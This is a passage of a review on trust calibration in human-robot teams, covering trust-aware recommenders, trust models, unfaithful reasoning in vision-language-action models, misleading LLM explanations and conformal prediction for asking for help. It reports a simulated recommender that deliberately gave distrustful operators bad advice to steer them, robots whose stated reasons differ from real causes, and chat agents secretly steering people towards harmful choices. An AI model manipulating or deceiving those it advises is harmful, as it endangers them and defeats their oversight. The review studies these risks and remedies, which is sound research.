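The Georgia Tech researchers left the recommender unchanged and gave the operator more information, while researchers at the University of Michigan built a recommender that estimates how much the operator trusts it and uses the estimate when choosing its advice. People trusted it more when it adopted their balance between speed and safety, but only if it had started without a good estimate of that balance. Their teams did not perform significantly better. The approach is also risky, because in one simulation the recommender's best strategy was to give distrustful people bad advice on purpose.

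### A search that trades time against injury

*Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023) describes a task much like the scout robot's. A simulated soldier searches 40 sites in a town for gunmen. A drone scans each site and reports the chance of a threat, and then an agent recommends either using an armoured robot for protection or going straight in. The robot takes about 15 seconds to deploy, but without it the soldier loses 5 points of health if a gunman is inside.

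Participants see the drone's estimate, the average search time with and without the armoured robot, and the recommendation. They do not see the agent's prior information about the sites or how it weighs health against time. The agent scores each outcome as

R = −w × (health lost) − (1 − w) × (time lost),

where w is a number from 0 to 1. In a related simulation, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, set the cost of an injury at 10 units of health and the cost of using the armoured robot at 10 units of time. If p is the chance of a threat, going straight in loses 10wp on average and using the armoured robot loses 10(1 − w). The armoured robot is therefore worth using when

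p > (1 − w) / w.

An operator with w = 0.8 should use it whenever the chance of a threat is above 25%. An agent with w = 0.6 would recommend it only when the chance is above 67%. They would disagree at a site with a 50% chance of a threat, although both had read the evidence correctly. An operator who doesn't know the agent's weights might conclude that it is bad at judging danger.

### A running estimate of trust

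Asking operators how much they trust an agent would interrupt their work. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, instead predict trust mainly from the agent's record. They represent it as a Beta distribution over trust levels from 0 to 1, whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Each success adds a fixed amount to α, each failure adds a fixed amount to β, and the predicted trust is the distribution's average, α / (α + β).

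Suppose that α starts at 100 and β at 50, that a success adds 10 to α, and that a failure adds 20 to β. Three pieces of advice might then change the prediction like this:

| Event | α | β | Predicted trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 50 | 0.67 |
| Good advice | 110 | 50 | 0.69 |
| Bad advice | 110 | 70 | 0.61 |
| Good advice | 120 | 70 | 0.63 |

Failures count for more here because earlier studies had found that they usually affect trust more than successes do. Trust also becomes steadier with experience. A failure at the start of this example would lower it by 8 percentage points, but by less than 1 point if α and β were ten times as large.

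If the agent is right with probability r, and s and f are the amounts that a success and a failure add, predicted trust eventually settles at

rs / [rs + (1 − r)f].

With s = 10 and f = 20, an agent that is right 80% of the time ends up with a trust level of 67%. Under this model, people who give failures extra weight will therefore keep trusting the agent less than its record warrants.

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who had each worked with four imperfect drones for 100 trials. They fitted the model's four parameters to each person, using trust ratings from ten training trials and then one rating every ten trials. The average prediction error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models. With a rating only every 25 trials, the error rose to 0.085.

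The model does not fit everyone. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) sorted people into three groups: 91 whose trust broadly followed the model, 25 "disbelievers" whose trust stayed low, and 14 "oscillators" whose trust the model predicted poorly.

The agent also needs a definition of success. In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) count advice as successful if following it turned out better than doing the opposite. By this measure, recommending the armoured robot at a site with a 60% chance of a threat is a failure if there turns out to be no threat, even though the precaution was sensible. In the 2024 simulation, trust was generally low when the agent and the operator were both extremely cautious, because the agent's advice so often seemed to have wasted time.

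### How predicted trust changes the advice

Early behaviour can give a rough idea of how often someone will comply, as it did with the learning scout robot, but the Michigan agent needs a prediction for each recommendation. It assumes that the operator simply follows the advice with a probability equal to their trust, t. Otherwise the operator decides alone, and picks the recommended action with probability q. The total probability that the operator takes the recommended action is

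t + (1 − t)q.

The value of q depends on how good the action looks under the operator's own weights. Suppose t is 0.6 and an operator deciding alone would choose the armoured robot 77% of the time. If the agent recommends the robot, the operator will use it with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.77, or 91%. If the agent recommends going straight in, the probability of using the robot is 0.4 × 0.77, or 31%.

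The agent uses these probabilities to calculate the average reward for each recommendation. It then adds the slightly discounted value of the trust expected at later sites. At the last site only the immediate reward counts, so the agent starts its calculation there and works backwards.

Planning for future trust can be harmless. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), a robot arm that cleared a table could build trust with easy objects before it tried to pick up riskier ones. But such planning can also lead an agent to recommend a worse action. Suppose an operator and an agent both have w = 0.8, and a site has a 40% chance of a threat. Going straight in loses 3.2 units on average, while using the armoured robot loses only 2. However, there is a 60% chance that there is no threat, and then advice to go straight in will look right afterwards. An agent that gave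 enough weight to future trust would therefore recommend going straight in, even though it is more dangerous.

### Learning the operator's priorities

The agent can use *Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning* to estimate the operator's weight w from their choices. The agent starts by assigning a probability to each possible weight. After each choice, it raises the probabilities of weights that make that choice likely and lowers those of the others.

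Suppose the operator's w is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8, trust is 0.5, and the chance of a threat is 50%. If the operator uses the armoured robot against the agent's advice, the simulation's formulas raise the probability that w is 0.8 to 98%. If the operator uses it on the agent's advice, that probability rises only to 65%, because trust alone could explain the choice. The agent therefore learns less about the priorities of operators who usually follow its advice.

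Bhat and Shi compared three versions of the agent. The *fixed* version assumed the operator shared its weights. The *learning* version estimated the operator's weights and used them to predict trust and behaviour, but kept its own goals. The *adaptive* version also adopted the estimated weights as its goals.

They ran two experiments with University of Michigan students, who each completed one mission with every version. In one, 30 students worked with an agent whose starting estimate came from earlier participants in the same kind of task, who had mostly cared more about health than time. In the other, 24 students worked with an agent that initially treated all weights as equally likely. Team performance combines the health and time left at the end, using the priorities each student had stated before the mission.

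| Starting estimate | Version | Average trust (0 to 1) | Agreement with advice (of 40) | Team performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From earlier participants | Fixed | 0.73 | 36.0 | 61.5 |
| From earlier participants | Learning | 0.71 | 35.3 | 60.3 |
| From earlier participants | Adaptive | 0.72 | 36.0 | 55.8 |
| All weights equally likely | Fixed | 0.42 | 28.2 | 45.9 |
| All weights equally likely | Learning | 0.45 | 28.7 | 49.1 |
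| All weights equally likely | Adaptive | 0.65 | 35.6 | 51.6 |

When the agent had no useful starting estimate, students trusted the adaptive version significantly more than the other two, agreed with it significantly more often, and felt less frustrated. Estimating the students' priorities without adopting them brought no clear benefit. Team performance did not differ significantly between the versions in either experiment.

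When the agent started with a good estimate, adapting made no significant difference to trust or agreement. Students were less inclined to rely on the adaptive version in future than on the fixed one (3.70 against 4.34 out of 7). Bhat and Shi suggest that the adaptive version's small adjustments may have made it harder to predict.

When the agent lacked a good starting estimate, the benefit of adapting may have come more from correcting badly chosen weights than from tailoring them to each person. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) gives early results from 12 students, who may be among the 24. In that study, the versions that did not adapt took their weights from the uniform starting estimate, which averages 0.5. With the penalties from the simulation, an agent with w = 0.5 never gains by using the armoured robot, yet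 23 of the 40 sites contained gunmen. A fixed agent with a good average estimate earned as much trust as one that adapted to each person.

Bhat and colleagues think the students chose in much the same way with all three versions of the agent, because they could usually decide from the drone's estimate and the search times alone. Agreement would then have risen because the adaptive agent's advice moved towards the students' decisions, not because it changed them. This would explain why trust rose but performance did not.

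An agent can therefore gain trust by recommending what the operator would have done anyway. This is reasonable if the agent and operator differ only in their priorities, but an agent that mistakes an operator's poor judgement for a preference would stop giving useful warnings. The experiments did not count right and wrong advice separately, so they cannot show whether the extra trust was better calibrated. Bhat and colleagues also warn against fully adopting an extremely cautious operator's goals, which could reduce both performance and trust. In their simulation, mismatched goals damaged trust mainly when threats were common.

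### When bad advice pays

*Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) simulates a 15-site search in which an agent advises whether to wear protective gear, and compares two models of how people behave when they distrust the agent. In the *disuse* model they ignore the advice and decide for themselves, while in the *reverse psychology* model they do the opposite of what the agent recommends.

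The difference matters because of how much recommending an action raises the chance that the operator will take it:

- under disuse, by [t + (1 − t)q] − (1 − t)q = t;
- under reverse psychology, by t − (1 − t) = 2t − 1.

The first figure is never negative, so recommending the best action never makes the operator less likely to take it. The second is negative whenever trust is below 0.5. If trust is 0.2, the operator wears the gear 20% of the time when the agent recommends it and 80% of the time when the agent advises against it, so the wrong advice protects this operator better.

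The problem gets worse when the recommender plans ahead. An operator who always does the opposite of what it recommends is as easy to steer as one who always obeys, but an operator whose trust is 0.5 is unpredictable. If α and β are both 100, a success raises trust from 0.5 to only 0.52, while a failure lowers it to 0.45. Bad advice therefore makes the operator predictable faster than good advice does. Each piece of bad advice also lowers trust further, which makes the next piece more effective.

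The agent manipulated operators because doing so maximised the mission score, which gave no value to trust itself. Guo and colleagues did not program this strategy. When operators behaved as the reverse psychology model predicts and the agent's sensors were accurate, teams scored −798 on average if trust started at 0.67 and slightly better, −768, if it started at 0.33. With the lower starting trust, trust had fallen to 0.22 by the end.

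Their correction adds a bonus to the agent's reward whenever its advice proves right. The bonus is worth about 30 points at the first site and almost nothing at the last, so the agent builds trust early and concentrates on the task later. In most situations the agent stopped deliberately giving bad advice, though not at the last site, where future trust no longer matters. The bonus barely changed the score with initially trusting operators (−801) but lowered it to −833 with initially distrustful ones. The distrustful operators' trust ended at 0.35 instead of 0.22.

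The bonus rewards advice that looks right afterwards, so it can favour the more dangerous action, as in the example with a 40% chance of a threat. This conflict was small in the simulation because the gear was worth wearing whenever the chance of a threat was above about 47%. It would be larger in a task where injuries mattered more.

A more accurate model of people may be a better remedy. The agent did not manipulate operators when it assumed disuse, meaning that distrustful operators ignore its advice and decide for themselves. When operators did behave this way, teams scored lower if the agent wrongly assumed reverse psychology (−809) than if it predicted their behaviour correctly (−711). Guo and colleagues cite evidence that people use reverse psychology on one another, but they did not test whether people do the opposite of what a robot advises.

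In the 2022 experiment, 45 people searched 100 sites with an agent that received a similar bonus and still assumed reverse psychology. No group worked with an agent that lacked the bonus, so the experiment does not show whether the correction worked. The Michigan researchers later switched to a version of the disuse model and dropped the bonus. Bhat and colleagues say this version avoids manipulation as long as the agent and the operator have the same goals. An agent that gave speed more weight than the operator did could still build trust at sites where both would choose the same action, then use that trust to send the operator into a dangerous building.

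### Why the operator may not notice

An operator who receives bad advice cannot easily tell whether the agent has a faulty sensor, has different priorities or is deliberately saying the opposite of what it means. The operator's distrust would even seem well calibrated, because the advice is bad.

An attentive operator might work out a fixed agent's goals from the pattern of its advice. For example, if the agent recommended the armoured robot only when the drone reported a threat above 67%, its w would be about 0.6 under the simulation's costs. But if the advice also depends on the agent's estimate of the operator's trust, the agent may give different advice at two sites with the same threat. The operator cannot see that estimate, so the pattern becomes much harder to interpret.

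People may also overestimate the agent. Losey and Sadigh (2019) observe in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* that people often assume a robot is rational. When they do not know its objective, they interpret each action as the best one for the objective they think it has. A robot can exploit this assumption to pursue its own objective more efficiently.

Researchers have direct evidence that people miss hidden goals in conversations with AI. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 people discuss hypothetical decisions with chat agents, some of which had secret instructions to steer them towards harmful options. In emotional dilemmas, people switched to a harmful option in about 42% of cases with the manipulative agents and 13% with a neutral one. Between 76% and 87% still found the manipulative agents helpful,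 and only 8% to 29% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, although the researchers did not ask about this directly. A chat agent has far more opportunity to persuade than a robot that says only "use the armoured robot", so these rates may not apply to such a robot.

Displaying the agent's weights would let operators object to its goals, for instance if it treated an injury as no worse than a short delay. It would not reveal reverse psychology, because an agent with exactly the operator's goals could still use it. To detect reverse psychology, the software would have to record the action the agent calculated was best for the mission and compare it with the one it recommended. Engineers could check the record afterwards, or prevent the agent from recommending anything but the action it ranked best.

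### Adjusting trust in both directions

The bonus in the Michigan model only rewards the agent for gaining trust, but good calibration sometimes requires the operator to trust less. The argument for adaptive calibration is that the same operator may need encouragement at one moment and a warning at another, and a fixed display cannot adjust to that change.

*Adjust for Trust* measured how doctors' reliance on a simulated AI assistant's diagnoses varied with their trust in it. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. The researchers then had the assistant give reasons for its advice when trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. Across the study's tasks, this reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. Forced pauses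 reduced over-reliance but not under-reliance.

The assistant responded to the level of trust regardless of whether its current advice was right, so it could give a distrustful doctor persuasive reasons for a wrong diagnosis. The method also needed people to rate their trust after every problem, and the researchers could not predict high and low trust accurately enough from the interaction alone.

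Body language may help replace the ratings. *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2026) reports that a model using such signals could predict which robot movements people would trust more at close range. The researchers had not yet tested a robot that adjusts its behaviour to these predictions as it works.

Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, try to judge each opinion instead of the operator's general trust. A *contextual bandit* is an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among several options using facts about the case, and learns from the reward each choice brings. Here the facts include the operator's opinion and the recommender's. The bandit estimates the best answer, and an indicator marks each opinion to be trusted or distrusted depending on whether it matches that estimate. The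 method needs no access to the recommender's internal workings, so it could work with closed software.

Henrique and Santos report gains of 10% to 38% in total reward on three sets of past decisions, though no algorithm was best on all three. One set contained 8,619 diagnoses by specialists who had watched colonoscopy videos and seen an AI system's opinion. The reported scores imply that the specialists were right about 85% of the time and that the best bandit would have been right about 96% of the time. A bandit based on decision trees would have been right only about 75% of the time, less often than the specialists without any help. The diagnoses covered only 504 lesions, so the best bandit may have done well partly by recognising cases it had already seen.

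No operator saw the indicator while making a decision. People might ignore it or follow it too readily, since it is a second recommender whose reasoning they may not understand. The indicator also needs the correct answer soon after each decision, and a rescue team may not find out for hours whether a rejected route was safe.

### Aiming for enough trust

Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, argue that a team needs only enough trust for its current task. They call this *satisficing* trust, after the term for accepting what is good enough. The robot can try to raise trust that is too low, for example by explaining a mistake, or warn people about its limits when trust is too high. The team can also reduce how much trust it needs by giving a person more control.

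An operator with more control over the robot loses less by following bad advice, so a smaller share of the advice has to be right for following it to be worthwhile. That share was 60% in the earlier example, where following good advice was worth 10 and refusing was worth 6. Suppose the operator can now stop the robot partway through a mistake, which raises the value of following bad advice from 0 to 3. The threshold falls to (6 − 3) / (10 − 3), or about 43%, even though the robot is no more reliable than before.

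Webb and Hunt propose that teams agree before a mission on when control should change hands. A slow robot mapping an empty building might work alone, while an unreliable drone near civilians would need close supervision. During the mission, software would estimate trust from signs such as how often people take over from the robot. Another possible sign is how closely a person's movements match those of the robot they use most, which correlated with changes in trust in an earlier experiment with 22 people. Webb and Hunt have not tested the framework as a whole.

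A robot that aims for "enough" trust has less reason to maximize it, but software that measures trust and acts to change it could still manipulate people. Webb and Hunt hold that people must remain responsible for keeping the robot's goals in line with human values and must be able to change its priorities during the mission, a safeguard that the adaptive Michigan agent lacks. An operator could then tell the agent directly to put safety before speed, instead of rejecting its advice until it learned to do so.

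## Robots directed by language models: stated reasons and calibrated uncertainty

A language model lets an operator tell a robot in ordinary words to put safety before speed, and lets the robot reply the same way. But the robot can give a fluent reason for any action, even if something else caused it. In text-based experiments, explanations written by language models led people to accept more right answers but did little to help them reject wrong ones. A robot can also signal uncertainty by asking for help when more than one option is plausible. A statistical method can set the threshold for asking, but its guarantee holds only on average and in conditions like those used for calibration.

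### From instructions to movements

A language model is a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It can direct a robot as a planner, choosing a step such as "put the plastic bowl in the microwave" for other software to carry out. A *vision-language-action model* instead turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Google DeepMind released its most capable model of this kind in November 2026, according to *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026). Its July predecessor could already control a robot's whole body and make fine finger movements (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). A companion model interprets video, uses software tools and helps robots cooperate (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*).

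Some of these models write out their reasoning before they act. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, studied one called DeepThinkVLA. It writes a short text naming the objects in view and the next motion, produces ten small movements based on the image, the instruction and that text, and then starts again. Designers of such models argue that people can read the text and correct it. In an earlier experiment that Trinh and colleagues describe, rewriting a robot's reasoning according to human feedback raised its success rate on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%.

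### A fluent reason and the real cause

The scout robot filled in sentence templates with values from its own model, so it could state only what that model contained. A language model asked why the robot turned left can generate the kind of reason people usually give for turning left, without drawing on the calculation that led to the turn. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish *functional* reasoning, which improves a robot's actions, from *faithful* reasoning, which reflects how the robot chose them.

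Imagine a search robot that advises a rescuer to take the left corridor "because there is rubble in the right one". The right corridor is shorter and does contain rubble. But in the robot's training data, passable corridors were usually well lit, and it actually chose the left corridor because it is brighter. The rescuer can see the rubble, so the reason seems sound. Engineers could test it by editing the camera image:

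| Change to the image | Advice if rubble was the cause | Advice if brightness was the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the rubble | Right | Left |
| Make the right corridor the brighter one | Left | Right |

The difference matters when the robot reaches a bright corridor with a collapsed floor. But changing only one feature can mislead engineers. If rubble and brightness would each be enough to produce the advice, removing the rubble won't change it, even though the rubble was one of the causes. Engineers therefore also need to change both together.

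Foutter and colleagues ran a similar test on models that plan a car's path. They used an image generator to add hazards such as fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 street scenes. In one scene with a cyclist, a planner trained for accurate paths generated the reasoning that the car should slow down, but its planned path sped up. Another model, Alpamayo 1.5, generated the reasoning that the car would yield, but its path steered without braking. A third planner, which the researchers had rewarded for keeping its scene description, reasoning and path consistent, planned to brake.

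To pass the whole test, a planner's reasoning and path both had to respond properly to the hazard and agree with each other. Even the third planner passed in only five scenes (7.6%), compared with three (4.6%) for Alpamayo, so the 1.6-fold improvement the researchers report rests on a difference of two scenes. The models also had not been trained on AI-generated images, so the test is weak evidence of how they would respond to real hazards.

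The results from about 20,000 real driving scenes in Germany are firmer. An AI judge, which had mostly agreed with human annotators in an earlier check, checked five links, such as whether the path fitted the stated justification. All five held in 43% of cases for the planner trained for accurate paths and in 61% for the one trained for consistency. The second planner's paths were about 4% less accurate.

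But consistency does not prove faithfulness, as Foutter and colleagues acknowledge. The search robot's advice fits its stated reason, and that reason fits the scene, but brightness caused the advice. Other researchers use "faithfulness" for similar consistency checks. In *Guardian* (2025), which presents a detector of robot failures, people checked 300 samples to see whether the detector's answer matched the conclusion of its written analysis. *Do What You Say* (2025) checks whether the outcome of a robot's movements matches its written plan. Such checks can catch a robot that contradicts itself, but they can miss a consistent explanation that leaves out the real cause.

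### Changing the written reasoning

Another test is to change the reasoning text while keeping the scene the same. If the text is only a commentary on the robot's actions, the robot will act as before.

Trinh and colleagues did this with ten simulated tabletop tasks, such as turning on a stove. All ten took place in the same scene, so the image alone could not show which task the robot should do. The researchers replaced object names in the instruction, the reasoning or both, and ran 600 trials of each combination:

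| Instruction | Written reasoning | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong object | 76.5% |
| Wrong object | Wrong object | 11.5% |
| Wrong object | Correct | 59.3% |

The written reasoning clearly affected the robot's movements, since correct reasoning raised the success rate from 11.5% to 59.3% when the instruction was wrong. But it was only one influence, because with a correct instruction the robot usually succeeded even when its reasoning named the wrong object. In three other sets of tasks, where language mattered less for working out the goal, wrong names in the reasoning lowered the success rate by only 3 to 6 percentage points. In those tasks, an operator would learn less about the causes of the robot's actions by reading its reasoning.

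Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, found a stronger effect in a driving model. They scored its choice of direction with F1, a measure that penalises both missed and false answers. Replacing the model's written reasoning with unrelated text cut the score from 72.1% to 11.8%, and changing only the directions in the original reasoning cut it to 16.8%. But when the same model had to draw a path to a target, the unrelated text increased the average error only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres. The written reasoning can therefore control one kind of output and have little effect on another.

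*Fast ECoT* (2025) measures how much a robot's action depends on its written reasoning by cutting that reasoning short and comparing the resulting action with the one the robot takes after reasoning in full. A larger difference means the action depends more on the missing text. The difference was notably small when the robot wrote no reasoning at all, probably because its underlying model had first learned to act without any.

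Even reasoning that controls a robot's action can leave out the original cause. Suppose poor lighting in an image led the search robot to write "the right corridor is blocked", and this sentence led it to advise going left. Editing the sentence would change the advice, but a tester would have to edit the image to discover the role of the lighting.

### Explaining after the decision

Lin and colleagues also trained models to choose an action first and explain it afterwards:

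| Order | Driving directions (F1) | Simulated robot tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No written reasoning | 73.5% | 62.0% |
| Reasoning, then action | 72.1% | 67.1% |
| Action, then explanation | 74.5% | 69.2% |

The last version did best even though its explanation came too late to affect the action. The researchers think that learning to write explanations improved the model's internal processing. Designers who want the best performance therefore have a reason to put the explanation after the action, where it cannot influence what the robot does. The explanation might still describe the causes correctly, but people could no longer test or correct the robot by editing the explanation. The gap narrowed when the researchers made the reasoning concise and organised it by cause and effect, with the driving model that reasoned first scoring 73.9%.

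Another solution is to have the language model describe what the robot's other software has recorded. The assistive robot in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) does this when something goes wrong. In tests, it correctly explained every failure to locate an object and 79% of errors in its record of the situation. A vision-language model without the robot's data was considerably less accurate. This method constrains the explanations somewhat, as the scout robot's templates did, but it works only for processes that leave a readable record, and a network that turns images directly into movements may not leave one.

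### How people respond to the explanations

User studies with robots have so far shown more about what people like than about whether they can spot bad advice. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) compared three designs for a robot that explains how it avoids obstacles. Participants rated the design that balanced detail with clarity highest. They also rated it as more dependable than one of the others, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.134).

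In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a language model's explanations helped participants judge plans more accurately but had little effect on their trust, which depended mainly on whether the plans were correct. Letting the model revise its plans showed some potential to raise trust but did not significantly improve judgement. These results are encouraging for explanations, although the study used a formal planning problem, not a physical robot.

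Robot research has not yet measured well how often such explanations lead people to follow right and wrong advice. *Model Reconciliation* leaves a user study to future work, as does *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026), which uses a language model to phrase explanations based on structured knowledge. The best available evidence comes from text tasks.

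Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave 125 high-school graduates science and mathematics problems from a difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Each person saw eight answers from a language model, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly. There were five groups of 25:

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | Explanations rated helpful |
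|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | – |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and that the model's full reasoning persuaded people whether or not the answer was right. Their figures support the second claim only weakly. People who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. The measure d′, used above for the RoboLeader experiments, is about 0.6 for the full reasoning, 0.5 for the arguments for and against, and 0.2 for the answer alone.

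The apparent advantage of two-sided arguments in rejecting wrong answers is also uncertain. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the standard error of the difference between two groups is about 7 percentage points. The fall from 54.2% to 46.9% is about one standard error.

The helpfulness ratings are more worrying. Participants rated one-sided arguments as the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, but a different language model from the one that produced the answers had written those arguments. Like the cadets who saw only a confidence figure, participants felt they understood a process they had learned almost nothing about. Those who found the full reasoning helpful accepted the answer 87% of the time, and only 56% of their judgements were correct. The experiment did not test how well participants understood the model.

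An earlier experiment, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), also used text questions. Palod and colleagues report that explanations made people in that experiment rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. Sources and inconsistencies give people something to check, as the scout robot's microphone did.

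### Robots that ask when they are unsure

A robot can also express doubt by asking a question. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, a method for deciding when a language-model planner should ask. It uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical technique that returns a set of possible answers large enough to include the right one in a chosen share of cases.

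Suppose that someone tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. KnowNo works as follows:

1. The language model proposes four possible next steps, and the software adds "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. The probability it gives to each letter is that option's confidence score.
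3. Beforehand, the researchers collected calibration cases in which they knew the right option. For each one, they calculated an error score, 1 minus the model's confidence in the right option.
4. They chose a threshold q from these error scores. In a new case, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q.
5. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose.

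With 400 calibration cases and a 15% error target, the position of the threshold is

(400 + 1) × (1 − 0.15) = 340.85,

rounded up to 341. The threshold is therefore the 341st smallest error score. If that score is 0.80, the robot keeps every option with at least 20% confidence. With 55% for the plastic bowl and 30% for the metal one, both remain and the robot asks. With 75% and 12%, it would use the plastic bowl without asking.

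The method works because the error score of a new case that resembles the calibration cases is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. The right option is in the set whenever that score is no higher than the 341st smallest, and the chance of this is at least 341/401, or just over 85%.

This argument holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate. Unreliable scores lead to a looser threshold, which keeps more options, so the robot asks for help more often. In Ren and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 was biased towards certain answer letters but still reached the 85% target. The robot asked for help in 86% of cases with GPT-3.5 and 67% with a better model.

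The researchers tried the method on two real robots:

| Task | Target | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting three toy foods by a person's taste | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% of trials |
| Handling objects in an office kitchen | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |

Without help, the robots completed 38% of the sorting tasks and 51% of the kitchen tasks. With a simpler method, which added options until their total probability reached a set level, the kitchen robot planned equally well but asked for help in 81% of trials. It completed fewer tasks than it planned correctly because the guarantee covers the robot's choice of step but not its ability to carry that step out.

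Sorting takes several steps, and each action affects what the robot faces next. For such tasks, Ren and colleagues treat the whole task as one calibration case and use the model's lowest confidence in the right option across all its steps.

### What the 85% covers

The guarantee is an average over calibration sets as well as new cases. With the 341st score, about one calibration set in a hundred would give coverage below roughly 81%. Ren and colleagues therefore used a stricter threshold in their experiments, which meets the target for 99% of calibration sets. With 400 cases and a 15% error target, this threshold is roughly the 357th smallest score.

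A robot can also have a high average and still do poorly on hard tasks. If 80% of its tasks are easy and the rest are hard, it could include the right option in its set in 95% of the easy cases and only 45% of the hard ones, and still reach 85% overall. An operator who faces a hard case therefore cannot assume an 85% chance that the right option is in the set.

The 85% guarantee also does not apply separately to the times when the robot acts without asking, though an operator would probably assume it does. The kitchen robot planned wrongly in 13% of trials and acted without help in 33%. If all its errors fell in that 33%, it was wrong in 39% of those trials. The real share may be much lower, but the guarantee does not rule out 39%.

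*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the calibration cases must also resemble the new ones. The guarantee does not hold if a robot is calibrated in a tidy kitchen and then used in one full of smoke. Conformal prediction could correct for a camera that has always missed gunmen, since the calibration cases would include those misses, but not for a camera that breaks after calibration.

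Finally, the person has to answer correctly. Ren and colleagues assumed that people would, and many of their tasks depended on what the person wanted, which people usually know. The scout robot's operators could not have answered "Is this building safe or dangerous?" The question would have warned them, much as a low confidence figure did, but they would still have had to decide whether the gear was worth the time. People might also choose carelessly from a list or assume that it must include the right option. The wording of the question could make a difference, since *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites evidence from text tasks that questions designed to make people think about an answer can help them notice false claims.

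### Later methods

Recent work extends conformal prediction to other parts of a robot's decisions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model for use with the method and, like KnowNo, calibrates on whole missions. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies the method to a vision-language model that checks a robot's possible actions. *CPNav* (2026) uses it to choose a robot's movements as it searches for an object in an unfamiliar place. A guarantee can extend to new buildings only if the calibration cases come from a representative sample of such buildings.

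When the operator does not know the answer, the robot may be able to gather more evidence. *CovNav* (2026) describes a follow-up by Ren and colleagues in which a robot answers questions about its surroundings and uses the size of the answer set to decide whether to keep exploring. A scout robot could likewise take another reading when both "safe" and "dangerous" remain possible.

These methods need a set of options to score. According to *INSIGHT* (2025), KnowNo does not apply directly to vision-language-action models, which produce low-level movements instead of choosing among named steps. An operator would struggle to choose the right movement from a list of joint angles. *INSIGHT* looks for signs of uncertainty in the model's output that should trigger a request for help.

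Other researchers estimate the chance that the whole task will succeed. *VLAConf* (2026) calculates it from the model's internal features, using records of past successes and failures, without changing the model. *CalVLA* (2026) instead trains the robot model on task outcomes so that its confidence better separates successes from failures. This training separated them better than several alternatives, though not clearly better than a simple linear readout. The robot also completed fewer tasks on average, so an operator could get better warnings from a robot that fails more often.
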